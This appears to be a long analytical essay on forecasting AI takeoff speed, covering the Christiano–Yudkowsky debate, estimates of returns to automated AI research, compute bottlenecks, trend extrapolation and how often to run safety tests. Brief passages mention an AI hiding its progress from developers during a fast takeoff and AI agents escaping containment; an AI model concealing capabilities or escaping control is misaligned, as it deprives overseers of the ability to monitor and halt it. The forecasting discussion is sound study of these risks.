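4. AI developers are improving the same kind of ability, so they may reach a similar threshold.

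Brain size alone doesn't seem to explain why only the step from chimpanzees to humans changed the planet. According to Alexander, the number of neurons roughly quadrupled in that step, but it had also roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees.

It was also quick by evolutionary standards. Seven million years is 1.4% of the 500 million years since the Cambrian period, and 1.4% of the history of AI is about one year. Alexander calls this comparison forced, and there is no good reason to expect a similar change in AI to take the same share of its history.

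Christiano replies that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, which depended on things other than science, technology or the ability to pass on knowledge. An ability that isn't being selected for can stay far below what is possible and then rise quickly, much as the altitude record did with the Paris Gun. AI developers do select for usefulness, so Christiano expects them to find such gains early and in small steps.

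Yudkowsky grants that AI developers have a different aim from evolution's, but thinks human evolution still shows what kinds of minds are possible. Selection for chipping hand axes and outwitting rivals produced brains that could also design nuclear plants. A modest change can therefore bring many skills at once, and AI developers might come across a similar change.

The ape example is decent evidence that such a steep stretch exists, but much weaker evidence that developers will cross it in one step. Whether they do depends on how much each design differs from the last and on what they have been trying to improve.

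Culture may explain much of the gap. AI Impacts suggests that humans may owe their success more to the intelligence of groups, through innovations such as language, than to individual intelligence. Suppose each generation passes on a skill correctly with probability p. The skill then lasts 1/(1 − p) generations on average, which is 10 at p = 0.90, 20 at 0.95 and 100 at 0.99. A group that invents one skill per generation can hold the same number of skills at once. A small improvement in teaching, from p = 0.90 to 0.99, could thus multiply the group's knowledge tenfold without making its members much cleverer.

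If this is right, the comparison with AI is less direct, because language models learn from human writing and so start with much of what human culture has accumulated. But cultural learning would itself be a small change with a large effect, so this explanation still involves a threshold, though a different one.

AI Impacts would find the argument more convincing if researchers identified mental abilities that evolution had plausibly been optimising for and in which individual humans are radically superior to apes. It would also help to know how much of humans' success comes from individual ability rather than shared knowledge.

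### Would developers miss something simple?

Christiano's reply works only if developers notice simple changes that would make AI much more useful. Critics answer that researchers sometimes overlook useful ideas. For example, much of the field neglected neural networks for years after an influential 1969 book set out the limits of simple networks.

Developers also have only partial control over what they improve. They choose a training target, such as predicting text or passing automatic tests, but nobody fully understands what training produces. If the target leaves out something important, a valuable ability could be within reach for years while nothing selects for it, as perhaps happened with chimpanzees.

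Defenders of Christiano's view say that developers only need to keep whichever versions are more useful, which doesn't take great foresight. They add that evolution never selected for usefulness in science or technology. One defender compares evolution to a physicist who takes up abstract algebra late and learns it fast. The physicist's progress looks sudden only because the earlier effort went into physics.

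A thought experiment helps distinguish the two sides. Suppose someone bred monkeys for thousands of generations, always choosing the ones that had made the most progress towards a technological civilisation. If their abilities rose steadily, the jump in human abilities probably came from what evolution had been selecting for. If their abilities instead stagnated and then rose sharply, the cause would be how minds work.

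The history of AI offers some evidence on whether researchers overlook simple, powerful designs for long. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reports the AI researcher Sholto Douglas's view that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. Many researchers already knew about attention, its central component. If Douglas is right, the field overlooked a simple and powerful design, but only for about two years.

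Even a short delay in discovering an idea matters more when computing power is growing fast. If developers use four times as much computing power each year, and they discover an idea two years late, they first apply it with sixteen times as much as they would have used two years earlier. An idea that works best at large scale would therefore produce a bigger jump than if they had discovered it earlier.

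### One key insight

Another argument starts from the premise that general intelligence is fundamentally simple. People tend to discover simple things in one or a few steps. If a simple thing is also extremely valuable, at least one of those steps must bring a huge gain.

AI Impacts mentions two reasons to think that intelligence might be simple: evolution found it relatively quickly, and the mental moves needed to play the board game Go might suffice for many other intellectual tasks. Yudkowsky compares the insight needed for general intelligence to the achievement of the Wright brothers, who built the first aeroplane that could fly at all rather than enlarging one that had failed.

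AI Impacts replies that large discontinuities are rare even though society has invented many simple things. The Wright Flyer illustrates this reply as well as the argument, since aircraft took another 16 years to cross the Atlantic. Bitcoin is a similar example. Yudkowsky points out that no cryptocurrency a year earlier had 95% of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions, but cryptocurrency was still small and hard to use in 2010 and took years to become a large industry.

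Language models are better evidence that general intelligence has a simple design than that it will arrive in a sudden leap. GPT-3 had much the same design as GPT-2 and about a hundred times as many parameters, and it could do far more. Apparently, enlarging a fairly simple model can make it much more capable. But if developers already have the main insight, further progress will mostly come from adding computing power and data, which they usually do in steps.

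In comments on the debate that Alexander reports, Matthew Barnett noted that the GPT models had mostly continued an older trend in perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. The writer Gwern replied that the continuation was surprising, because each method eventually stops bringing gains and the trend continues only if someone finds another. Nobody could have predicted from perplexity alone when the models would become useful.

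Christiano replied that he was happy to forecast gradual change in things people care about, such as the money AI earns or the jobs it does, and asked Yudkowsky to propose a better measure. The request seems fair, but it does not fully answer Gwern's point, because a forecaster has to choose the measure before knowing where the useful threshold lies.

More recent evidence suggests that much of the progress in AI came from many modest improvements. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, describes a study comparing text collections and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better designs did, and the data improved mainly through better filtering and better ways of producing artificial text. This is what one would expect if progress averages over many parts, but the study covers only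 that stage and cannot rule out a large insight in the future.

The speed of the existing trend also makes it hard for one insight to count as a discontinuity. Suppose developers increase training compute fourfold each year. An insight that achieves the same result with a tenth of the compute is then worth

ln 10 / ln 4 ≈ 1.7 years.

To put AI ten years ahead of trend, the insight would have to reduce costs by a factor of 4¹⁰, or about a million. A thousandfold saving, worth five years, would fall short of AI Impacts' ten-year cut-off but still shock everyone. The best evidence for the one-insight argument would be a new design that matched the largest models at a tiny fraction of their cost.

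### Self-improvement and the number r

Yudkowsky emphasizes self-improvement in particular. He imagines minds that run a million times faster than human ones and could do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. He doubts that such minds would need the usual year and a half to produce the next generation of computer hardware. Past trends came from human researchers who were not getting smarter, so they might not hold once the researchers do get smarter.

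Christiano replies that AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky answers that a nuclear pile behaves very differently at a multiplication factor of 0.999 than at 1.001.

Let A be the capability of AI software and C the total research effort so far. Let r be the number of times A doubles whenever C doubles, so A is proportional to C^r. Suppose AI systems do all the research, so the effort they add per month is proportional to A.

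For A to double, C must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). The next doubling of A therefore requires 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the last one. But AI systems now supply effort twice as fast. Each doubling thus takes

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes one unit of time, the results are:

| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Time for endlessly many doublings |
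|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.19 | 24.6 | no limit |
| 0.99 | 1.007 | 10.3 | no limit |
| 1.00 | 1 | 10 | no limit |
| 1.01 | 0.993 | 9.7 | 146 |
| 1.25 | 0.87 | 5.8 | 7.7 |

So r = 1 is a threshold. Progress keeps slowing when r is below 1. When r is above 1, progress keeps accelerating until something outside the model stops it, since no real system can double infinitely often in a finite time.

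However, progress just above the threshold looks much like progress just below it for a long time. At r = 1.01, the ten doublings that make software about a thousand times better take only 6% less time than at r = 0.99. A chain reaction goes through thousands of generations in an instant, while AI may have only a few dozen doublings before it meets physical limits. Alexander also points out that nothing in AI corresponds to neutrons dying out. Even at r = 0.8, capability grows as the fourth power of time. Yudkowsky's comparison is right that a threshold exists but exaggerates how sharply AI progress would change there.

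The model starts only after AI has taken over all the research. Suppose that before then AI does a share *a* of the work in negligible time and people do the rest at their old pace. Research then runs 1/(1 − *a*) times as fast, which is 2 times at 50%, 10 times at 90% and 100 times at 99%. A steady rise in automation could therefore produce a very steep rise in speed, mostly over the last few percentage points.

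*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's estimate of the share of its research and development that AI completes with only broad human supervision. The estimate was 1% in March 2026 and 26% in August. At 26%, the formula gives a speed-up of at most 1.35 times. The actual effect could be larger if AI also helps with the remaining work, or smaller if supervision takes a lot of time.

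### Estimates of r

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates how fast the amount of computing needed for a fixed task is falling and divides this by the growth of research staff at AI companies. Efficiency grew by 0.92 a year and staff by 0.86, both measured in natural logarithms, so

r = 0.92 / 0.86 ≈ 1.07.

The estimate is sensitive to the figure for staff growth. If staff had grown by 0.95 instead, r would be 0.97 and progress would slow down. Tadepalli's range for staff growth alone, from 0.64 to 1.15, gives values of r from 1.44 down to 0.80.

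Tadepalli also lists earlier estimates for individual fields. In the model above, software that is F times better improves F^(1 − 1/r) times as fast, so progress becomes ten times as fast once F reaches 10^(r/(r − 1)). The last column gives this value of F.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Range | Software improvement needed for tenfold pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | never reached |
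| Recent AI models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | about 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 1,000,000 |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | about 70,000 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | about 130 |

Most of the central estimates of r are above 1, but for a forecaster, how far above 1 matters far more than whether r exceeds 1 at all. At r = 1.89, a 130-fold improvement in software would raise the pace of progress tenfold. At r = 1.07, the same improvement would raise it by less than 40%.

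Tadepalli adds a condition that a single r doesn't capture. AI must become more efficient at the research tasks it can already do and also become able to do more of them. Otherwise, the tasks that still require humans limit the pace of research. The usual model leaves this out and implies that enough first-year computer science students could outdo a brilliant researcher.

Tadepalli estimates how quickly AI is taking over new tasks by combining METR's time horizons with the distribution of task lengths. Each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only humans could do before. The resulting return is 3.45, well above the required 1, so efficiency is more likely to be the bottleneck.

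Tadepalli then repeatedly drew random values for all the uncertain quantities, and both conditions held in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli stresses that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the ranges only roughly span the published evidence. The count also includes draws in which r is barely above 1, where acceleration could take a very long time to become noticeable. Better data on efficiency would help most, since both conditions held in 0% of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency gains and 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

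Chan and colleagues use estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. They calculate that if r stayed in that range after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. In the simple model, if the first doubling takes nine months, as Tadepalli's efficiency figure implies, a tenfold rise takes 2.4 years at r = 1.9 and 6.2 years at r = 1.2. Chan and colleagues presumably assume a faster start.

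A faster start is plausible, because automation could suddenly enlarge the research workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, if expert-level AI costs about as much to run as today's systems. The leading companies now employ thousands. If effective research effort rose a thousandfold at once, the software would have to double about forty times before progress slowed to its old pace, even at r = 0.8.

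A dramatic burst of progress is therefore possible even if r is below 1. If AI takes over research in stages, the same gain will be spread over a longer period, as Christiano expects. The gain will be much smaller if the additional AI researchers have to wait for computers.

### Scarce computing power and slow experiments

Researchers need computers to test their ideas, and the number of computers may not grow as fast as the number of AI researchers. Suppose useful research effort grows in proportion to A^s, with s below 1. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − s) times as long as the last, so progress accelerates only if r · s exceeds 1. With r = 1.25, progress accelerates at s = 1 but slows for any s below 0.8.

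How far s falls depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe this by the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is below 1, a shortage of one input limits the value of the other. For example, with σ = 0.5, research output might be

2/(1/L + 1/K),

where L is research labour and K is computing power for experiments. If both start at 1, raising L to 100 increases output from 1 to only 1.98, and no amount of labour can bring it above 2.

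Whitfill and Wu find that if σ is below 1, a software-only explosion requires returns so high that a constant number of human researchers could also cause one. If σ is above 1, an explosion looks at least possible. Tadepalli, whose own model leaves out experiments, says estimates of σ range from no substitution to easy substitution.

Whether a software-driven explosion is possible depends largely on how large useful experiments must be. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that it is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. But small experiments might remain informative, since researchers already predict the behaviour of large models from much smaller ones. Data on how companies divide their computing power between experiments and AI researchers would help to settle this, but the companies hold most of that data.

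Estimates of r from past growth may also be too high to apply to a software-only explosion, in which the number of computers would stay fixed. Tadepalli divides efficiency gains by the growth of staff alone, but companies were also buying far more computers, which probably produced some of the gains.

Training also takes time, and large runs can last three months or more. Suppose each run brings one doubling, the first doubling takes nine months, and r is 1.25. After about eight doublings, the model predicts a new doubling every three months. Training time would then limit progress to roughly three times its starting pace. Developers can partly avoid this limit by repeatedly improving an existing AI model or by making training more efficient, but nobody knows how much those methods can help.

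### Erdil and Patel in November 2026

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is among the more sceptical forecasters. Erdil told Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, that better AI would have to use a fixed stock of computers much more efficiently, and that the feedback would have to continue over many orders of magnitude. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance over the next three years, and gives 2040 as a median date for full automation. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who took part in the same conversation, puts the chance above 50%.

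Patel's view changed within three months. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By 13 November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He changed his mind partly because METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, but he gives particular weight to mathematics, where AI went from unreliable addition to solving famous open problems in about three years.

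Patel thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that AI does best. Researchers try many ideas, combine results from neighbouring fields and check whether a number improves. Developers care mainly about whether a method works, so they can benefit from many small successes even if AI never invents a deep new theory.

Cindy Wu objects that choosing a good metric is most of the difficulty, because AI systems can learn to raise their scores on a poor one without getting more capable. Patel answers that several good metrics already exist, including prediction error on unseen text and how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game. Improvements found on one task have also tended to carry over to others. For example, developers built the transformer for translation, but it also works for images. This is a reasonable argument that researchers can check their results, but a test may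 still be expensive if it has to be large.

The success in mathematics is therefore better evidence that AI can do much of the research than that r is high or that there will be enough computing power. Erdil's doubts are mainly about r and computing power. Erdil also helped produce the estimate for computer chess, the only field in the table with a central estimate below 1.

Patel expects automated research to compress the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6, which took about six years, into one year. For feedback alone to make progress six times as fast, software would first have to improve about 45-fold if r = 1.89, or 47,000-fold if r = 1.2. A sudden increase in the research workforce could make much of that improvement unnecessary. Patel's forecast seems plausible if r is near the estimate for language models, or if extra AI researchers are useful without many more computers. Otherwise, Erdil's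 caution seems better founded.

### How firmly people hold their views on continuity

*Continuity Assumptions* (Jan Kulveit, 2022) suggests why such disagreements last. Kulveit thinks researchers' expectations about jumps come more from a lifetime of doing mathematics and science than from particular facts about the world. Single observations therefore do little to change these expectations, and clever people can usually reinterpret them to fit what they already believe. His example is the debate between Christiano and Yudkowsky, who had made little progress towards agreement despite years of discussion. A commenter doubted that the two had discussed takeoff speeds at all between 2018 and 2021, which weakens the example.

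Holding on to a view can also be reasonable. Christiano and Yudkowsky predict nearly the same thing before any jump occurs, so most observations should not change anyone's mind. After the debate they found one question to bet on, whether AI would soon win the International Mathematical Olympiad. Yudkowsky thought this slightly more likely than Christiano did. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in mid-2025. Even if this result had been twice as likely under Yudkowsky's view as under Christiano's, someone who was 95% confident in Christiano's view should have dropped only to about 90%.

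Kulveit distinguishes a cliff from a very steep slope, where intermediate systems exist and developers can test them and stop. A commenter asked what difference this makes if AI goes from a preschooler's level to superintelligence in 24 hours. Kulveit replied that developers with good oversight could still halt training partway. Another commenter objected that an AI might hide its progress during that time. People who agree that progress is continuous can thus still disagree about whether developers could intervene in time.

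Readers of the debate did change their minds somewhat. In a survey that Alexander cites, the median answer moved from 5 to 7 on a scale from 1 (strongly Christiano) to 9 (strongly Yudkowsky). On the forecasting site Metaculus, the probability of Christiano's predicted order of events fell by about four points, to 69%. But they were responding to arguments, while Kulveit's claim is about observations.

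Several forecasters changed their views in 2026 in response to events. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that sceptics once named the signs that would alarm them, such as AI agents escaping containment or solving famous mathematical problems. Aaronson changed his view when those things happened. He also complains about people who switch to a new test whenever AI passes the old one, the behaviour Kulveit describes. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, now thinks enormous changes may come within months rather than years.

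Patel, Aaronson and Häggström changed their minds after many developments rather than one, and mainly about how soon and how fast AI would advance. Neither fact contradicts Kulveit. Aaronson's warning signs even fit the gradual view fairly well, because they appeared in weaker systems before stronger ones arrived.

Christiano's latest forecast is harder to reconcile with his old one. He told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that superintelligence has about a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year if development does not slow down. World output is nowhere near doubling in four years. If superintelligence came that soon and transformed the economy quickly, output would double in one year before it had doubled in four, contrary to his original prediction. Christiano might still describe the underlying progress as continuous, so he may have changed his mind about its speed but not its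 continuity.

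## How a forecaster can decide when to trust a smooth trend

Forecasters can check how well trend lines have predicted progress in the past, even if they disagree about why a technology is improving. Researchers do this by hindcasting, which means making a forecast using only the data available at some past date, then comparing it with what happened.

### How well extrapolation has worked

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, hindcast the costs of 62 technologies, from beer to computer memory, each with 10 to 39 years of data. They compared six formulas. One was a general form of Moore's Law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. Another was Wright's law, also known as the experience curve, in which cost depends on the total number of units ever produced, x:

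cost = B · x^(−w)

Here B and w are constants. If w is 0.32, cost falls by 20% each time total production doubles.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's Law close behind. The two are hard to tell apart because total production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case, so a fixed fall in cost per doubling of production was also a fixed fall per year. Their forecasts differ when production growth slows. Under Wright's law with w at 0.32, cost falls by 7% a year when total production grows by 25% a year, but by only 1.5% a year when it grows by 5%. Another formula, which combined the two laws, fitted past data well but forecast badly, so a close fit is a poor reason to choose a curve.

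Forecast errors grew steadily with the number of years ahead. Using data ending in 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that home solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

A later hindcast, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), again found Wright's law only slightly more accurate. When one law's forecast was far off, the other's was usually off in the same direction and by a similar amount. Agreement between the two therefore gives a forecaster little extra confidence.

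Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, described progress as a trend with random shocks. If y is the logarithm of cost, then

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t),

where μ is the average yearly change and n(t) is a shock with standard deviation K. The shocks are lasting, so one good year lowers the cost in every later year. A forecaster should therefore start from the latest value and not assume a return to the old line.

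If the forecaster estimates μ from the last m yearly changes, the expected squared error of a forecast τ years ahead is

K² · (τ + τ²/m).

The τ comes from new shocks piling up, and the τ²/m from the error in the estimated slope, which matters more the further one extends the line. With K at 0.15, a typical error multiplies or divides the forecast cost by these factors:

| Years ahead | Slope from 5 yearly changes | Slope from 16 yearly changes |
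|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 2.7 |

Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies with 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, each based on only five yearly changes. The errors grew with the number of years ahead, much as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice the size implied by the formula because shocks in neighbouring years tended to go in the same direction. Some trends did break, but the breaks were not large or common enough to make the forecasts useless.

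They expected the price of solar panels to keep falling by about 10% a year from 2013, a total drop by a factor of 5.5 by 2030. Their formula, adjusted for correlated shocks, gives a typical error of a factor of 2.8 over that period. This let them estimate a chance of about 5% that panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013, which is more useful than the trend line alone.

These results probably make extrapolation look somewhat better than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly improved, including nuclear power, whose cost had risen. They judged this from each technology's full history, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. Both hindcasts also used unit cost, which is close to what buyers care about, and AI Impacts found few jumps in metrics of that kind. The results are therefore a poor guide to progress measured by record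 heights or pass-or-fail tests.

Technologies that improved faster also improved less steadily. Across the 53 technologies, K, the size of the shocks, was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly fall in the logarithm of cost. That gives shocks of about 0.10 when the logarithm falls by 0.1 a year, and 0.40 when it falls by 0.5. Forecasts that extend an unusually steep trend are therefore likely to have larger errors than most.

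### Whether to flatten the line

In general forecasting, it often pays to assume that a trend will weaken. A damped trend multiplies each future year's gain by a further factor φ between 0 and 1:

y(t + h) = y(t) + r · (φ + φ² + … + φ^h)

A damped trend multiplies the forecast yearly gain by a constant φ, below 1, each year. If φ is 0.9, the forecast for the next five years adds 3.7 years' worth of progress at the old rate, the forecast for the next ten adds 5.9, and the total never exceeds nine years' worth. Spyros Makridakis and Michèle Hibon published the results of the M3 forecasting competition in 2000. It compared methods on 3,003 series, mostly from business and economics, and damped trends were more accurate on average than undamped ones.

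The case for damping technology forecasts is less clear. Farmer and Lafond found that progress fell slightly short of the trend in long-range forecasts, though they could not rule out chance for forecasts of up to 11 years. The review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a 2021 comparison of expert and formula-based forecasts for six energy technologies. All the methods tended to underestimate how fast costs would fall.

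Recent AI forecasts also tended to be too slow. Todd (2026) checked 18 months of forecasts against results in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In August 2025, Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026.

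Todd's explanation is useful to a forecaster choosing between two trends. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. Todd often forecast a point halfway between the fast and slow trends, and progress followed the fast one. Damping the trend would have made those forecasts worse. But this case covers only one technology over 18 months. The same acceleration affected all the forecasts Todd scored, so they amount to far fewer independent tests than there were forecasts.

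When projecting a trend many years ahead, a forecaster should use specific information about its causes if there is any, and otherwise should probably damp the trend.

### What to check before extending the line

A forecaster should shift the forecast if an answer indicates the direction of a change and roughly when it will come. If the answer only gives reason to trust the trend less, the forecaster should widen the forecast's range.

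| What the forecaster finds | What to do |
|---|---|
| The metric is a single pass-or-fail result | Widen in both directions |
| Few people have tried to improve the metric | Widen upwards |
| An excluded technology will soon meet a missing requirement | Shift up from that date, by the size of its lead |
| A rival is improving faster from below | Steepen the slope from the date it catches up |
| Progress feeds back into its own rate | Steepen if the effect is measurable, otherwise widen upwards |
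| The design will leave the tested range | Widen, mostly downwards |
| The inputs cannot keep growing as fast | Flatten from the date growth slows |

An aggregate is more trustworthy than a single result only if its components change independently, so a forecaster should look for anything that could change them all at once, such as a new training method. The best way to predict a pass-or-fail result is to forecast a graded measure first and then convert that forecast to pass or fail.

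Rivals tend to release a slightly worse version first, but only if they are competing on the metric itself. Nobody was competing on altitude before the Paris Gun.

An unmet requirement is one of the few warning signs that can help a forecaster estimate when a jump will come, as well as how wide the forecast's range should be. Suppose a technology is 40 points better than the record holder but is excluded because it doesn't meet a requirement, and it has a 70% chance of qualifying within a year. The expected gain is 28 points, but the forecaster should not predict a 28-point gain, because the actual gain from this source will be either 0 or 40.

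For a rival that is behind but improving faster, the time until it takes the lead is

gap ÷ (rival's slope − leader's slope).

If a leading technology gains 6 points a year and a rival 20 points behind gains 14, the rival will overtake it in two and a half years. The record will then rise by 14 points a year instead of 6, without any jump when the lead changes.

This check can fail if nobody measured the rival while it was weak. On Epoch AI's index, for example, the best score before reasoning models was 130.0, in June 2024, and models without reasoning gained about 6 points a year. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, entered in September at 136.6, about five points above that trend, or 0.9 years ahead of it. The record then rose by 14 points a year. Someone watching public scores would have seen a small jump and then faster growth, but no weaker reasoning models catching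 up beforehand.

When feedback speeds up progress, a forecaster needs evidence of how strong the effect is. The forecaster can shift the central estimate by the speed-up already measured and widen the range above it in case the effect is stronger.

Moving a design outside its tested range mostly adds downside risk, because a good design has more ways to get worse than to get better. A forecaster should judge that risk by how much the design changes, not by how much time passes. Extrapolation may be safer for a product that stays much the same for five years than for one whose main dimension triples next year.

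It is often easier to predict that an input will reach a limit than to predict when. In early 2026, the post *METR Time Horizons* argued that time horizons were doubling about every 3.5 months partly because companies were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning from a small base. Once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of their computing power, they would no longer be able to expand it so fast. The post's best guess was that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, returning to a doubling every seven months. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues still found a doubling time of 3.6 months. The argument may still prove right, but a forecaster who had predicted slower growth from the start of 2026 would have been too early.

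### Cotra's forecast for 2026

On 14 January 2026, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for AI's time horizon on METR's software tasks at the end of the year, with a 60% chance of a result between about 15 and 40 hours. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about five hours. Extending the long-run trend gave a little under 20 hours by December, and Cotra added a few hours because the recent pace might be faster.

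Three weeks later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which had a measured time horizon of about 12 hours. By 5 March, Cotra expected the horizon to exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

The new measurement was too uncertain to justify this revision alone, and Cotra did not take the figure literally but also gave weight to other results. Of the 19 software tasks in the test set that would take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time but only four reliably. AI agents had also built a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months.

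Giving the recent slope more weight would have helped most. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt estimated that year's doubling time at about 135 days. At that rate, five hours in late November would grow to about 40 hours by the end of 2026, the top of Cotra's 60% range. Cotra's median of 24 hours implies a doubling time of nearly six months, so Cotra, like Todd, had chosen a value between the two slopes.

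Keeping the slow and fast slopes separate would have widened the forecast. If the logarithm of Cotra's January forecast followed a bell curve, the forecast gave about a 1% chance of more than 100 hours. If Cotra had instead put half the weight on a slow branch centred at 19 hours and half on a fast branch centred at 40 hours, each with the same spread as the original forecast, that chance would have been about 3.5%. This would have been an improvement, but no check available in January would have made 100 hours look likely.

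Cotra also mentions a possible threshold that the earlier trend could hardly have revealed. An hour of debugging is almost impossible to split among several people, while a month-long project divides fairly easily. If agents could reliably complete 80-hour tasks, they might break up much larger projects among themselves, and the time horizon could rise extremely fast. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing up a six-month project cleanly might take two months. The possibility is still a reason to raise the upper end of the forecast as agents approach tasks of that length.

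Other forecasters made a smaller change on similar evidence. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, had used a median doubling time of 5.5 months. Kokotajlo shortened this to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5.

Cotra's March forecast did not require a further acceleration. Going from 12 hours in early February to 100 at the end of December means doubling every 3.5 months, almost exactly the rate that Kinniment and colleagues later reported. Nobody may ever be able to score the forecast properly, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

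### A forecast with several branches

The Epoch Capabilities Index poses the same problem in late 2026. A straight line through the record scores from September 2024 to June 2026 typically misses them by only about 1.2 points, so ordinary scatter is unlikely to explain why Claude Fable 5.2 scored so far above the trend. But its score is just one data point, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) point out in *The Epoch Brief*.

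If the record rises from Fable 5.2's score of 174 at the old rate of 14 points a year, it will be 188 in a year. At twice that rate, it will be 202. There is also some chance of a jump. A jump of 25 points, equal to nearly two years of progress at the old rate, would raise those forecasts to 213 and 227.

The weights below are illustrative, and a reasonable forecaster could choose quite different ones:

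| Branch | Weight | Centre | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old slope | 50% | 188 | 4 |
| Doubled slope | 45% | 202 | 4 |
| Jump | 5% | 220 | 12 |

METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9 supports the doubled slope. nostalgebraist's suggestion that Anthropic was gaining late from reasoning training supports giving that slope less weight, since other companies have already had that gain. The historical base rates can't settle how much weight to give the jump, because they cover jumps equal to ten or more years of progress and this one is much smaller.

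The mean is

0.50 × 188 + 0.45 × 202 + 0.05 × 220 ≈ 196.

The variance combines the spread within each branch with each branch's distance from the overall mean, and gives a standard deviation of about 10. The jump raises the mean by just over one point but accounts for more than a third of the variance. A forecast that reports only the mean would therefore barely change if the jump were left out.

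The mean is also a poor prediction of the actual score. In this mixture, the chance of a score within 2 points of the mean, 196, is about 9%, compared with 19% for 188 and 18% for 202. Todd's halfway forecasts also fell between two more likely outcomes.

The gap exists partly because only two slopes were used. METR's estimate that included all developers was a speed-up of 1.4 times, which would bring the record to about 194. Adding a branch for that estimate would fill in much of the middle. The lower speed-up might describe the whole industry better than Anthropic's figure, though the record depends on whichever company is ahead.

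New releases can shift the weights quickly. Suppose that new records arrive after three and six months, and that a score typically misses its branch's path by 3 points. The old slope leads to 177.5 and then 181, the doubled slope to 181 and then 188. Leaving jumps aside, the doubled slope starts with 47% of the weight:

| Score after 3 months | Score after 6 months | Doubled slope's weight after 3 months | After 6 months |
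|---|---|---|---|
| 177.5 | 181 | 31% | 3% |
| 177.5 | 188 | 31% | 87% |
| 181 | 181 | 64% | 10% |
| 181 | 188 | 64% | 96% |

After three months the branches are only 3.5 points apart, so the score changes the odds by a factor of only two. After six months they are 7 points apart, and a score on either branch changes the odds by a factor of 15. One strong release is therefore too little evidence for certainty, but after two a forecaster should no longer predict the midpoint between the branches.

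The calculation treats the starting score of 174 as exact. If Fable 5.2's true level was 171, a doubled slope would lead to 178 and 185, and the forecaster would give the doubled slope too little weight. Treating the starting score as uncertain too would be safer.

The forecaster has to update the chance of a jump separately. If a jump was equally likely at any point in the year and none has happened after six months, the 5% chance falls to about 2.5%. Scores of 181 and 188 would then raise the end-of-year forecast to about 202, with a standard deviation of roughly 6, much of it still due to the possible jump.

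### How often to test for safety

The fast branch matters most for safety testing. A developer may find that a model is safe with its present safeguards and keep improving it until the next test. Tests must be close enough together that the developer can run the next one and act on the result before a plausible fast branch would cross the safety margin.

Let M be the distance from the latest score to the level at which the safeguards stop being enough, e an allowance for error in the score, v the rate of progress on the fast branch, and d the time needed to test and respond. The longest acceptable gap is

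(M − e)/v − d.

Suppose a model is 10 points below the dangerous level, the score could be 3 points too low, and testing and responding take one month:

| Points gained per year | Time to cross the remaining 7 points | Longest gap between tests |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 6 months | 5 months |
| 28 | 3 months | 2 months |
| 42 | 2 months | 1 month |

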